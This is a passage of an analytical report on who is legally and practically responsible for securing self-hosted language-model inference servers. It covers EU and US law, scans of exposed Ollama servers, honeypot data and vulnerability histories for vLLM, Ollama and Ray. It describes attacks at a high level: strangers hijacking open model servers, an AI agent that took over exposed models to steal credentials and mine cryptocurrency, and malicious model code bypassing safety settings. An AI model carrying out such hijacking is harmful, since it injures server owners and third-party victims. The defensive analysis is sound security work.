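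Operators also need information from developers. Providers of general-purpose models must normally give documentation to companies that build on them, but the Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk. Under the European Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence has such a restriction, set at 700 million monthly users. An operator may therefore have a stronger legal claim to documentation for Llama than for a model under the more permissive Apache licence.

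### Who has to fix the inference server

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to assigning responsibility for flaws in the inference server, which CoSAI and Microsoft leave unassigned. The law covers software that customers install and run themselves, but generally not software they only access remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). An inference server that a company sells for local use is a product under the Act, while access to a managed model is usually a service outside it.

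From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. The duty to report already applies. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national incident response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the reporting duty extends to products marketed before December 2027.

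Most operators, however, use free inference servers, whose suppliers have lighter duties or none. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarizes it, a supplier that charges for open-source software is its manufacturer. A supplier that gives the software away usually isn't, unless it uses the software to make money from other products or services, or requires personal data for purposes beyond improving the software. Offering paid support separately does not by itself make the supplier a manufacturer. People who contribute code without controlling releases are not responsible for the product.

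The Act places the open-source steward between the manufacturer and the volunteer. A steward is an organization, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. It must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and, insofar as it takes part in development, report exploited vulnerabilities. It has no five-year support obligation, and authorities cannot fine it. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, looks like a steward. Ollama is harder to classify because the company gives away its server but sells a hosted service. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists steward status as one of an industry coalition's concerns that the final guidance did not resolve.

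An operator that wants a manufacturer with a legal duty to fix flaws can buy a commercial version of the inference server. It may already have such a manufacturer if its models run inside third-party software, as Wiz found was the case at many organizations. A company that sells such software in the EU must exercise due diligence over the open-source components and handle vulnerabilities in its product, even if the inference server's maintainers have no legal duty to do so.

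Operators usually have no duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that the Act does not cover software that a company's own IT team develops purely for internal use. The Act also does not require operators to install the fixes they receive.

It is also unclear whether weights alone count as a product. The Act defines software as computer code, and the European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains code as instructions for a computer. A file of weights contains numbers that a separate program interprets. A product that includes both a model and its server is easier to classify.

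### Who pays for injuries

The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over a network. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and each EU country has to put the new directive into national law.

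A product can be defective because its cybersecurity is weak or because the manufacturer fails to supply security updates while the product remains under its control. The update rule connects this directive to the support duties in the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw, but it may owe less, or nothing, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm.

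The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a free component into a commercial product and the component is defective, the company is liable for the resulting harm, not the component's non-commercial author. An operator that assembles a system from free parts may also be liable, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes those who develop a product for their own use. The Cyber Resilience Act would not regulate a diagnostic assistant that a hospital built for its own use, but the hospital could still be liable as the manufacturer if a tampered model injured a patient.

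Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or raise the level of risk. Because the test depends on risk, a short round of fine-tuning could meet it even if the compute used is thousands of times below the AI Act's threshold. However, a developer that published weights for others to fine-tune may have foreseen the change, and courts have not yet decided how the test applies.

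This directive does little for victims of an ordinary data leak. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The disclosure of someone's bank details falls mainly under data protection law.

### Personal data, wherever the model runs

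If an insurer decides to use claims letters in a model, it is the controller of the personal data in them, whether the model runs in its own building or on Microsoft's servers. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The AI Act leaves this duty in place. A model developer or tool maker that never receives the letters is neither controller nor processor for them. If the insurer uses its own hardware and staff, it may be the only party with a duty under Article 32.

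An inference server without a password would be hard to defend under this standard, because the precaution is cheap and well known. Whether late patching is defensible depends more on the facts, such as how serious the flaw was and how long a fix had been available. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate. An operator without records of its updates would struggle to prove this.

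The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to high-risk breaches. Fines for failing to secure data can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and victims can claim compensation separately.

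The theft of model weights may also count as a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a thief could extract customers' details from the insurer's fine-tuned model, the insurer would have to treat the weights as personal data. Theft of an unmodified open-weight model from the insurer's servers would reveal nothing about those customers.

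### The United States

The US has no general equivalent of these EU laws. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm the law compensates. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. A party that omits a precaution is negligent if *B < P × L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. If adding a password to a server costs $2,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $5 million leak, the expected loss is $50,000, so an operator that doesn't add one is negligent under this formula.

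Whether the operator owes a duty to protect personal data depends on the state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer who collects employees' data and stores it on an internet-accessible system must use reasonable care to protect it. The court allowed employees of a hospital group to sue over stolen data and to seek damages for purely financial losses. Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to protect personal information in a 2019 case about a state agency's accidental disclosure. Tool makers are harder to sue because of their licence disclaimers and the usual limits on tort claims over faulty code.

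Regulators do not face all of these obstacles. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor data security as an unfair business practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The closest precedent for late patching is the case of the credit bureau Equifax. In 2017, attackers entered its systems through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free open-source program, after the project had released a fix. Equifax had failed to install the fix, and in 2019 the company, not the open-source project, agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal agency and the states.

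Sector rules add more specific duties. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals to analyse risks to electronic patient records and control access to them. The FTC's Safeguards Rule requires lenders and other non-bank financial firms to have a written security programme that includes encryption and multi-factor authentication. New York's financial regulator requires insurers to report many security incidents within 72 hours. None of these rules was written for language models, but they apply to a self-hosted model because of the data it handles.

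Professional bodies can describe the work in more detail. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, lists safeguards for firms that run their own generative AI tools. It tells them to harden the machines, separate networks, verify open-weight models before use and let only essential staff access the weights. It also says that firms or their IT contractors should keep logs and have a plan to isolate, patch and restore a compromised system, and that updates should cover the underlying hardware or cloud environment as well as the application.

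Responsibility changes most clearly for stored data. When no outside provider manages storage, the Illinois ARDC makes the firm directly responsible for encryption, managing the keys, and verifying that it has deleted client data, logs and training inputs it no longer needs. A small firm may be used to a software supplier doing all of this.

The list draws on the 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners. Lawyers are meant to consider it, but it is not a new disciplinary rule. Its legal weight comes from their existing duty to make reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential. A firm that ignored the list and then lost client files would have trouble claiming that it had no guidance on what reasonable efforts might involve.

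### Whether a managed service transfers liability

A customer that moves to a managed service hands over many tasks but keeps most of its legal duties, and the provider usually owes legal duties too. Under the GDPR, the provider normally becomes a processor and must also secure the data. The customer remains the controller and must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. The Court of Justice has held that authorities can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller could not reasonably have agreed to.

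CoSAI assigns each activity one accountable party, whereas the GDPR lets a victim recover the full loss from either company if both bear some responsibility for a leak. The company that pays can then seek a share from the other. Victims therefore do not have to work out which company controlled which layer. The customer can avoid liability for compensation only by proving that it was in no way responsible. This is likely to be easier if the provider failed to patch a server the customer could not access than if the customer gave access to the wrong employees.

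US financial regulators take a similar view. New York's financial regulator told companies in October 2025 that they cannot delegate responsibility for complying with its cybersecurity rules to an outside service provider, and the FTC's Safeguards Rule requires firms to oversee their suppliers. Under the EU AI Act, an insurer that builds a health-pricing tool is the tool's provider, whether the model runs on the insurer's own server or is accessed through OpenAI's API.

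A managed service can still reduce the customer's legal risk, because the customer no longer has to prove that it patched the inference server or guarded the weights. The customer also has a paid supplier to claim against. How much it can recover depends on the contract. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the customer may bear most of the cost of a large breach.

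## What internet scans show about misconfiguration

Most frameworks make the operator responsible for restricting access to its inference server. Internet scans measure how often operators fail to do so. A missing password is the easiest of the four failures to count, because an outsider can find and test the server without the operator's help. Since 2025, security companies, academics and a blogger have published counts ranging from about a thousand servers to more than 300,000.

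### How a scan finds an open server

Cisco published one of the fuller accounts of the method in September 2025. The company started with Shodan, a search engine that contacts addresses across the internet and records the replies. Each kind of inference server normally uses a particular port, a number that determines which program on a computer receives a message, and many include their name in their replies. Cisco searched Shodan's records for machines that had replied on Ollama's usual port with the word "Ollama", so it did not have to contact millions of addresses itself.

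Testing for a password requires contacting the server. Cisco's program sent each server a harmless question with a known answer. A correct answer meant the server was running a model that anyone could use. A reply with the standard web code for "unauthorized" or "forbidden" meant the server had at least some access control.

Cisco found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers, more than 1,000 of them in the first ten minutes. Only 214 had a model running and answered a test question. Most of the others had no model loaded, although a stranger might still have been able to install one. A scan can therefore count reachable servers, servers that accept commands without a password, or servers that will generate text for a stranger. The largest published totals are counts of reachable servers.

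### The main counts

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) report the highest number, 320,102 services, in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. On 20 April 2025 they searched FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, for 15 programs that people use to build or run language models. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of the services and vLLM for 6,077. The total also includes 24,531 instances of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that many people use without any language model.

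Hou and colleagues tested only a sample of the servers running each program. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered at least one request sent without a password, compared with 10 of 362 (3%) for vLLM and 2 of 381 (0.5%) for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama. If the sample was representative, about 125,000 of all the Ollama servers answered at least one such request. Only 57% of the sampled Ollama servers responded to a request for text, which would mean about 89,000 overall.

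SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the public internet. Their report, *Silent Brothers*, counts 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Most did not stay online for long. 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced roughly three quarters of the sightings.

Other counts are closer to snapshots. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reports 12,269 Ollama servers without authentication in February 2026. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that a blogger repeated Cisco's Shodan search in April and found more than 25,000. According to Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November.

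The security company Intruder searched for servers by host name instead of by port. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes how the company searched public logs of website security certificates for host names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm". This produced about a million services to scan, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to the servers that listed a model, and 1,652 replied. This method misses servers that were never given a host name.

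*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the VPN company Mysterium found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Some of the other 98% may still have been protected, because many programs let anyone load their web page and then ask for a login on the page itself, which a test for HTTP authentication can miss.

| Study | Date | Count | What it counted |
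|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 320,102 | Reachable services from 15 programs |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 | Ollama hosts seen at least once |
| Cisco | September 2025 | 1,139 | Exposed Ollama servers, 214 with a live model |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Ollama servers without authentication |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan |
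| Marr (Intruder) | After September 2025 | 1,652 | Ollama servers that answered "Hello" |
| Paganini (Mysterium VPN) | September 2026 | 36,769 | Exposed AI endpoints of any kind |
| Cornelißen (Rapid7) | November 2026 | 7,675 | Open Ollama servers |

### Why the counts differ

Some of the gap comes from how long each study ran. SentinelLABS counted every host it saw over 293 days, while Rapid7 scanned on a single day. Internet providers also change the addresses of home connections, so a long study can count one computer several times.

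The choice of search engine probably matters more. FOFA listed 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025, and Shodan listed 1,139 five months later. Ollama's use can't have fallen by 99% in that time, so Shodan must have been missing nearly all of the services, unless FOFA's figure was grossly inflated. The gap between the two counts also undermines the most alarming trend in the data, the 22-fold rise on Shodan between September 2025 and April 2026. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognizing Ollama but argues that this cannot explain the whole increase. The FOFA figure suggests that better recognition could explain most of it.

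FOFA's count may overstate the number of real deployments. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name, all running from two internet addresses. They suspect automated hosting from a template, in which case these thousands of services may amount to one deployment. Any scan also includes some decoy servers that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

Censys provides better evidence of growth because it compares its own scans over time. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys counted 164,088 servers exposing AI-related software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. But 113,926 of the servers counted in July ran n8n, a tool for automating office tasks that can connect to AI models, so the rise may not hold for inference servers.

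### How an Ollama server becomes open

According to Ollama's documentation, a new installation listens at 127.0.0.1, an address every computer reserves for messages to itself, so it is not exposed to the internet. Hou and colleagues describe Ollama as public by default, which is wrong for an ordinary installation.

The documentation also states that Ollama's local interface does not require authentication. This does little harm while only programs on the same machine can reach it. But to let another computer use the model, the operator changes one setting, `OLLAMA_HOST`, to make Ollama accept network connections. If no firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can then use the model, delete it, install another, or create a new version with different standing instructions.

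Some operators expose the server without changing that setting. Many run Ollama in Docker, a program that packages software in containers. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's own example command for Docker makes the port reachable from other machines. On Linux, blocking the port with the common firewall tool ufw doesn't work because Docker's traffic bypasses it. Adding the local address to the command keeps other machines from reaching the port.

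Other companies' products can also expose an Ollama server. In August 2026, NVIDIA's NemoClaw left Ollama's interface open without a password in one Windows setup, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026).

### Whether the operator or the tool maker is at fault

Users have been asking Ollama for a built-in password since October 2023. In September 2024 the project turned down working code for one, and its founder suggested putting a proxy in front of Ollama "for the time being". A proxy is a separate program that receives each request and can require a login before passing it on. In December 2024 he explained that organizations authenticate users in many different ways, so Ollama would focus on its interface and leave access control to established proxies. Another maintainer closed another request in January 2025, describing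 Ollama as an inference engine and saying that external projects add other functions. LeakIX lists several more contributions that stalled or failed.

This position is defensible because Ollama is safe by default and only the operator knows which people and machines should have access. A company that already has a staff login system would rather connect it to a proxy than manage a separate password for each program. A proxy can also log requests, which LeakIX says Ollama doesn't do by default.

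LeakIX calls the decision negligence. It argues that most users are developers, researchers or hobbyists who follow the quick-start guide and change the network setting when they need access from another machine. These users will not configure a proxy, LeakIX says, so the software has to protect them. It also points out that without a password, anyone on the internet can try to exploit each new flaw in Ollama's code.

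LeakIX supports its argument by citing Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, databases that all shipped without authentication. Attackers compromised thousands of installations, and in January 2017 they wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. All three projects later changed their defaults. The comparison is imperfect, because Redis and MongoDB originally accepted connections from anywhere, while Ollama accepts only local connections by default. The closest model for Ollama is Redis's "protected mode" of 2016, which refuses outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them.

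LeakIX's count of 12,269 Ollama servers shows that thousands of operators did not set up a proxy that requires a login, but it does not show what share of operators that is. LeakIX's claim that "nobody" sets one up goes too far, because a server behind such a proxy would not be in the count and may not be recognizable as Ollama at all.

The scan results for Open WebUI are better evidence for secure defaults, since it asks users to log in unless the operator turns this off. Intruder found only 24 installations without authentication among more than 12,000, or 0.2%, and Hou and colleagues got a response from 0.5% of their sample. For Ollama, the same two studies found 31% and 80%. Some of this difference may come from the tests, since a scan can reach a chat page without reaching the interface behind it, and the two programs may attract different users. But many people run the two together,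 and it seems unlikely that they are careful with only one.

A password does not protect a system if the operator sets it up carelessly. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to various models, requires an administrator's key, and its documentation used "sk-1234" as an example. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed gateways accepted that key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). The operators copied an obvious placeholder, but the tool maker could have made the program reject it or generate a random key during installation. Marr found fixed passwords in the setup examples of other AI projects and recommends generating passwords at installation instead.

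#### Applying the cheapest-preventer test

A rough comparison of costs favours giving the duty to the tool maker. Suppose it takes an operator one hour to set up a proxy with a login. For the 12,269 servers that LeakIX found, that would be 12,269 hours of work. LeakIX estimates that Ollama could check a key with about 20 lines of code. Suppose that writing, documenting and supporting the feature nevertheless took an engineer a full year, or 2,000 hours, and that each operator then spent five minutes setting a key:

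- Every operator adds a proxy: 12,269 hours
- Ollama adds a key: 2,000 + 12,269 × (5/60) ≈ 3,000 hours

The hours are invented, but prevention would still take less work overall if the tool maker did it, even if its work took four times as long. The result also depends on how Ollama designed the feature. Requiring a key from everyone would slightly inconvenience the millions of people who use Ollama on a single laptop, with no benefit to them. They wouldn't notice the change if Ollama required a key only when the server accepts connections from other machines.

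A secure default also protects operators who don't know they run an inference server because it came bundled with other software, so the case for making the tool maker act first is strong. A company that exposes customer records is still responsible, since it could have checked whether its server was reachable from the internet. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to ship products in a secure default configuration from December 2027. Even if Ollama counts as a manufacturer, it could argue that its default of accepting connections only from the same machine already meets the requirement.

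insecurestack blames a third group, the cloud companies that rent out the machines. Hosts such as Hetzner, OVH and Contabo have attracted customers with tutorials and one-click templates for self-hosting models, but with little guidance on security. A template is another place where one party could fix the problem for many others. The host writes it once, and it could close the port or generate a password before the customer ever logs in. In CoSAI's framework and in the general cloud rule, this would still be the customer's job.

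### What strangers do with open servers

Decoy servers give some evidence of how often strangers use open servers. From late October 2026, the fraud-detection company Vectoral ran 14 decoys that imitated misconfigured Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours.

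About 76% of the requests asked for information about the server, such as which models it had or which version it ran. Some of these probably came from researchers and search engines doing the counts described above. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything, and some of their prompts tested which model was really answering. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. Attempts to change the models or the server's settings made up 0.7% of requests and came from 342 addresses.

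Fourteen decoys cannot represent every open server, and attackers who recognize a decoy may leave it alone. Rapid7 scanned real servers in November and checked the model list on each of the 7,675 open Ollama servers for entries the owner was unlikely to have made. According to Cornelißen, 4,209 servers (54.8%) had at least one such entry. Some entries from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not noticed them for five months.

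This figure is the closest the scans come to an incident rate. It may be too low, because intruders can delete their entries, or too high, if owners made some of the unusual entries themselves. Many of the traces also look like tests of whether the server would run a command, which do little damage in themselves. On 55 servers, the entries referred to sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords, but Rapid7 had no proof that anyone had obtained the files.

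Strangers may also run up bills for a server's owner. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's own cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger might have been able to use those models through that account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many of the servers were signed in.

Some individual cases involve more serious misuse. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig described an attacker who used somebody else's open Ollama server to run a hacking tool. The server had no password, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw. Sysdig says open servers appeal to attackers because, unlike paid services, they don't limit or bill each user and keep no record of who is responsible. By October, attackers had automated the process. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks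 at victims’ expense*, reports that Symantec found an AI agent that took over exposed models and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

These attacks may harm people with no connection to the operator. If a criminal uses an operator's model to break into another company, the operator loses some electricity and computing time, while the other company bears most of the damage. Operators therefore have less reason to add a password than the total harm would justify, which is another argument for a default that doesn't depend on their diligence.

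### Whose servers they are

Scans identify internet addresses, but an address often gives little indication of who is responsible for it. In one SentinelLABS classification, 56% of the Ollama hosts were on ordinary telecom networks, which include home connections. In another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and 32% were on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Between 16% and 19% of the hosts fitted no category.

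LeakIX says the servers it found "aren't hobbyist setups on home networks" and points to the four hosting companies with the most of them. Those four account for 4,097 of the 12,269 servers, or one third, but a hobbyist can also rent a cloud server for a few dollars a month. insecurestack is more cautious, noting that nobody can tell from outside whether a server is a student's project or processes customer data for a regulated company.

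Some of the servers clearly belong to organizations. When Intruder sent "Hello", it got replies from assistants that appeared to handle health questions and manage cloud systems. Cisco found customized models whose names alone were enough to identify the host. A stranger may be able to use such a model and also copy its weights. None of the studies estimates what share of the servers belong to organizations.

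The scans also cannot show what share of all self-hosted models is misconfigured, only the share among servers that face the internet. They miss servers on private networks, which include those run by careful operators and those that every employee can reach without a password.

The scans also cannot show whether managed services are safer. A managed service is meant to be reachable from the internet and requires a key from every customer, so a search for missing passwords would find almost nothing wrong with it. Attackers instead get in with stolen keys and accounts, which a scanner cannot distinguish from legitimate use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims who received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

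## What vulnerability records show about patching

A password keeps most strangers out of an inference server, but it doesn't fix flaws in the server's code, and some attacks bypass it. Vulnerability records list the versions that contain a flaw, the version that fixes it, and some of the dates when people acted. Each record has a CVE number from a public catalogue run by MITRE, a US non-profit. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details such as severity ratings, and many security scanners rely on it to tell operators which of their programs need updating.

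### From discovery to the operator's server

A fix passes through several organizations before it protects anyone.

| Step | Who must act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Whoever finds the flaw | Tells the tool maker privately |
| Repair | Tool maker, and the makers of any components inside its product | Write and release a fixed version |
| Announce | Tool maker | Tells users that the release fixes a security flaw |
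| Number | MITRE or another authorized organization | Issues a CVE number |
| Repackage | Commercial distributor, if the operator uses one | Rebuilds its packaged image with the fix and tests it |
| Install | Operator | Replaces the old image and restarts the server |
| Clean up | Operator | Changes any passwords and keys that may have leaked |

A commercial distributor is a company, such as Red Hat, that packages open-source software and sells support for it. A container image is the file from which an operator starts a container. Updating the machine's operating system does not update the software inside the image, so an operator that updates its machines diligently can still be running an old inference server.

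vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* makes a vulnerability team responsible for assessing reports, working out a fix with the maintainers, drafting an advisory, and coordinating the release of the fix and the advisory.

Some organizations learn of a flaw before the public does. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced an early-warning list open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. Under a broader version of the policy, vLLM considers any organization that ships or uses the software if it has a substantial internal deployment, established security and compliance teams, or a record of contributing to the project. A large bank could qualify, but a small law firm would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers and the rest of the public.

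### A vLLM flaw with two sources

CVE-2026-22778 became public on 2 February 2026. It affected vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, and version 0.14.1 fixed it. An outsider could run commands on the server by sending specially made media files. The attack combined vLLM error messages that revealed information about the server's memory with a flaw in how vLLM's bundled video decoder handled certain files.

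Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the decoder problem to a separate flaw with a CVE number from 2025. An operator that saw the earlier record would have needed to know that its inference server contained the decoder to recognize that the flaw was relevant. The list of software components that CoSAI wants suppliers to provide would help operators identify such dependencies.

Red Hat rated the vLLM flaw 9.8 out of 10, but according to Orca Security (2026), it did not affect servers without video or other multimodal models. Orca said nobody had confirmed an attack when the details came out. It also warned that requiring an access key was not a complete defence, because one route into the server processed requests before checking the key.

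Orca suggested that operators who could not update immediately switch off video and restrict network access. Red Hat listed no workaround that met its standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability. An operator whose application depends on video would therefore have had to restrict who could reach the server until it installed the fix.

### A setting that vLLM ignored

Some models come with their own program code, which the inference server runs while loading them. If an attacker plants malicious code in such a model, loading it can give the attacker control of the server. vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that should prevent downloaded models from running code unless the operator allows it.

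NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw, published on 21 January 2026, that let a model's code run at startup without any check of this setting. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.1 until version 0.14.0 fixed it. An attacker needed influence over the model files but no access to the server's interface, so protecting the interface with a password would not have prevented the attack.

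On 26 March, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) received the record for CVE-2026-27893, a flaw in vLLM. Two files always gave models permission to run code, even when operators had explicitly refused it. Version 0.18.0 fixed this. In June, NVD added another flaw that let a malicious model run code, though only on servers running Python in an optimized mode that skips some checks. Version 0.22.0 fixed it.

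Keeping up with these fixes took a careful operator a lot of work. An operator that moved to 0.14.0 on 21 January and served video models had to update again on 2 February, and once more in late March to make its setting work. If it used the optimized mode, it needed a fourth update in June. Each update could change how the application behaved, so the operator would want to test it first.

An operator that had correctly configured vLLM not to run model code was still exposed because the software ignored the setting. Only vLLM's maintainers could make the setting work. CoSAI and Microsoft make the operator responsible for securing the inference server, but neither addresses cases where the software ignores a safe setting.

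The flaw was less dangerous in practice than its severity rating suggests. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, which appears to describe the same flaw as CVE-2026-27893, says it mainly affects servers that load models from the NemotronVL or KimiK25 families. The attacker must also get the operator to load a malicious copy. Red Hat recommends loading only trusted models and blocking access to untrusted model repositories. An operator that had checked the developer's signature on its model files would have been fairly safe even before the fix.

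### Ollama's unannounced fix

CVE-2026-7482 let anyone who could reach an Ollama server's interface read parts of its memory, which could contain other users' conversations, the standing instructions for each model, and access keys for other services. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, and servers with that setting were not open to outsiders.

In *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the data security company Cyera says it reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February. Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 24 February, according to Hartmann's *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026). The release notes described new features and did not mention a security fix.

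Ollama asked Cyera to apply for the CVE number. Cyera proposed using GitHub's advisory system, which it expected to be faster than MITRE, and warned that users would not know the update was urgent. Cyera applied to MITRE on 2 March and had not received a number by 26 April, so it turned to Echo, another organization authorized to issue them. Echo assigned one within two days.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) dates the public record to 4 May, 69 days after the fix. Cyera gives the publication date as 1 May, but its timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, a date that doesn't exist, so MITRE's date is safer. On 12 May, 11 weeks after the fix, Red Hat (2026) opened an alert for community packagers, who repackage software for free operating systems, and left them to check whether the flaw affected their package.

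Until early May, scanners that depended on NVD could not detect the flaw. Operators that installed every release promptly were protected without knowing it, while those that skipped the release containing the fix because they didn't need its new features stayed exposed. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker who studied the changes could have found the flaw before most operators heard of it.

#### Who should have told operators

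Ollama was best placed to warn operators. It had acknowledged the vulnerability to Cyera by 25 February and could have added a sentence about it to the release notes in minutes. Cyera could have published its findings as soon as the fix was out, but without a CVE number, scanners would still have missed the flaw, and attackers would have had a detailed description of it. MITRE was slow, but it had no direct contact with operators, and Ollama did not need its permission to warn them.

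Announcing a flaw shows attackers where to look, and some operators need days or weeks to install an update. But keeping quiet about a fix helps only if most copies update themselves in the meantime. Ollama's Windows application does, while an operator that runs Ollama in a container has to replace the image. vLLM coordinates its advisories with its fixes, which gives operators who update manually a reason to hurry.

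EU law might not have changed the outcome. The reporting duty that took effect in September 2026 covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and it is uncertain whether Ollama counts as a manufacturer.

#### When the updater is the weakness

Automatic updates also carry risk. Hartmann describes two other flaws, in the updater for Ollama's Windows application. Unlike the macOS updater, it did not check an update's signature before running it. An attacker who controlled the network, such as hotel Wi-Fi, could substitute a program that would run each time the user logged in.

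The security company Striga reported these flaws in late January. Ollama did not answer for weeks, and Poland's national incident response team published them on 29 April, when no fix existed. Ollama added a fix to its code on 11 May but had not released it to users by the next day. Hartmann advised users to turn off automatic downloads until the fix was released, which meant installing every other security fix by hand. Users who had updated to 0.17.1 to stop the memory leak still had the faulty updater.

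Hartmann's company, Mondoo, sells software that tracks vulnerabilities, so it benefits from his conclusion that public records are not enough, but the Ollama dates support that conclusion.

### Ray's disputed flaw

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Red Hat's packaged image of vLLM includes Ray, so an operator can have a copy without choosing it. In November 2023, researchers published five flaws in Ray. *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), from Ray's maker Anyscale, reported that the company had already fixed four of them. Anyscale had applied a fix on its own servers for customers of its hosted service, but everyone else had to install a new version.

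Anyscale did not fix CVE-2023-48022, which concerns Ray's lack of authentication and lets anyone who can reach its job interface run any program. Anyscale replied that Ray is meant to run any program, so operators have to keep untrusted machines away from it. It did not consider the missing authentication a vulnerability "or even a bug", and it feared that operators would rely on a built-in login and fail to isolate their networks. But it agreed to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of defence.

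MITRE records a campaign in which attackers used the interface to exploit Ray servers on the public internet, stealing computing power and exposing sensitive data. The security company Oligo disclosed it in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun in September 2024. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on expensive AI processors, and rival groups shut down one another's programs on the same machines.

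Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the earlier campaign. They confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were decoys. Oligo sells protection against such attacks. It said the campaign did not involve Anyscale's hosted service or paid products.

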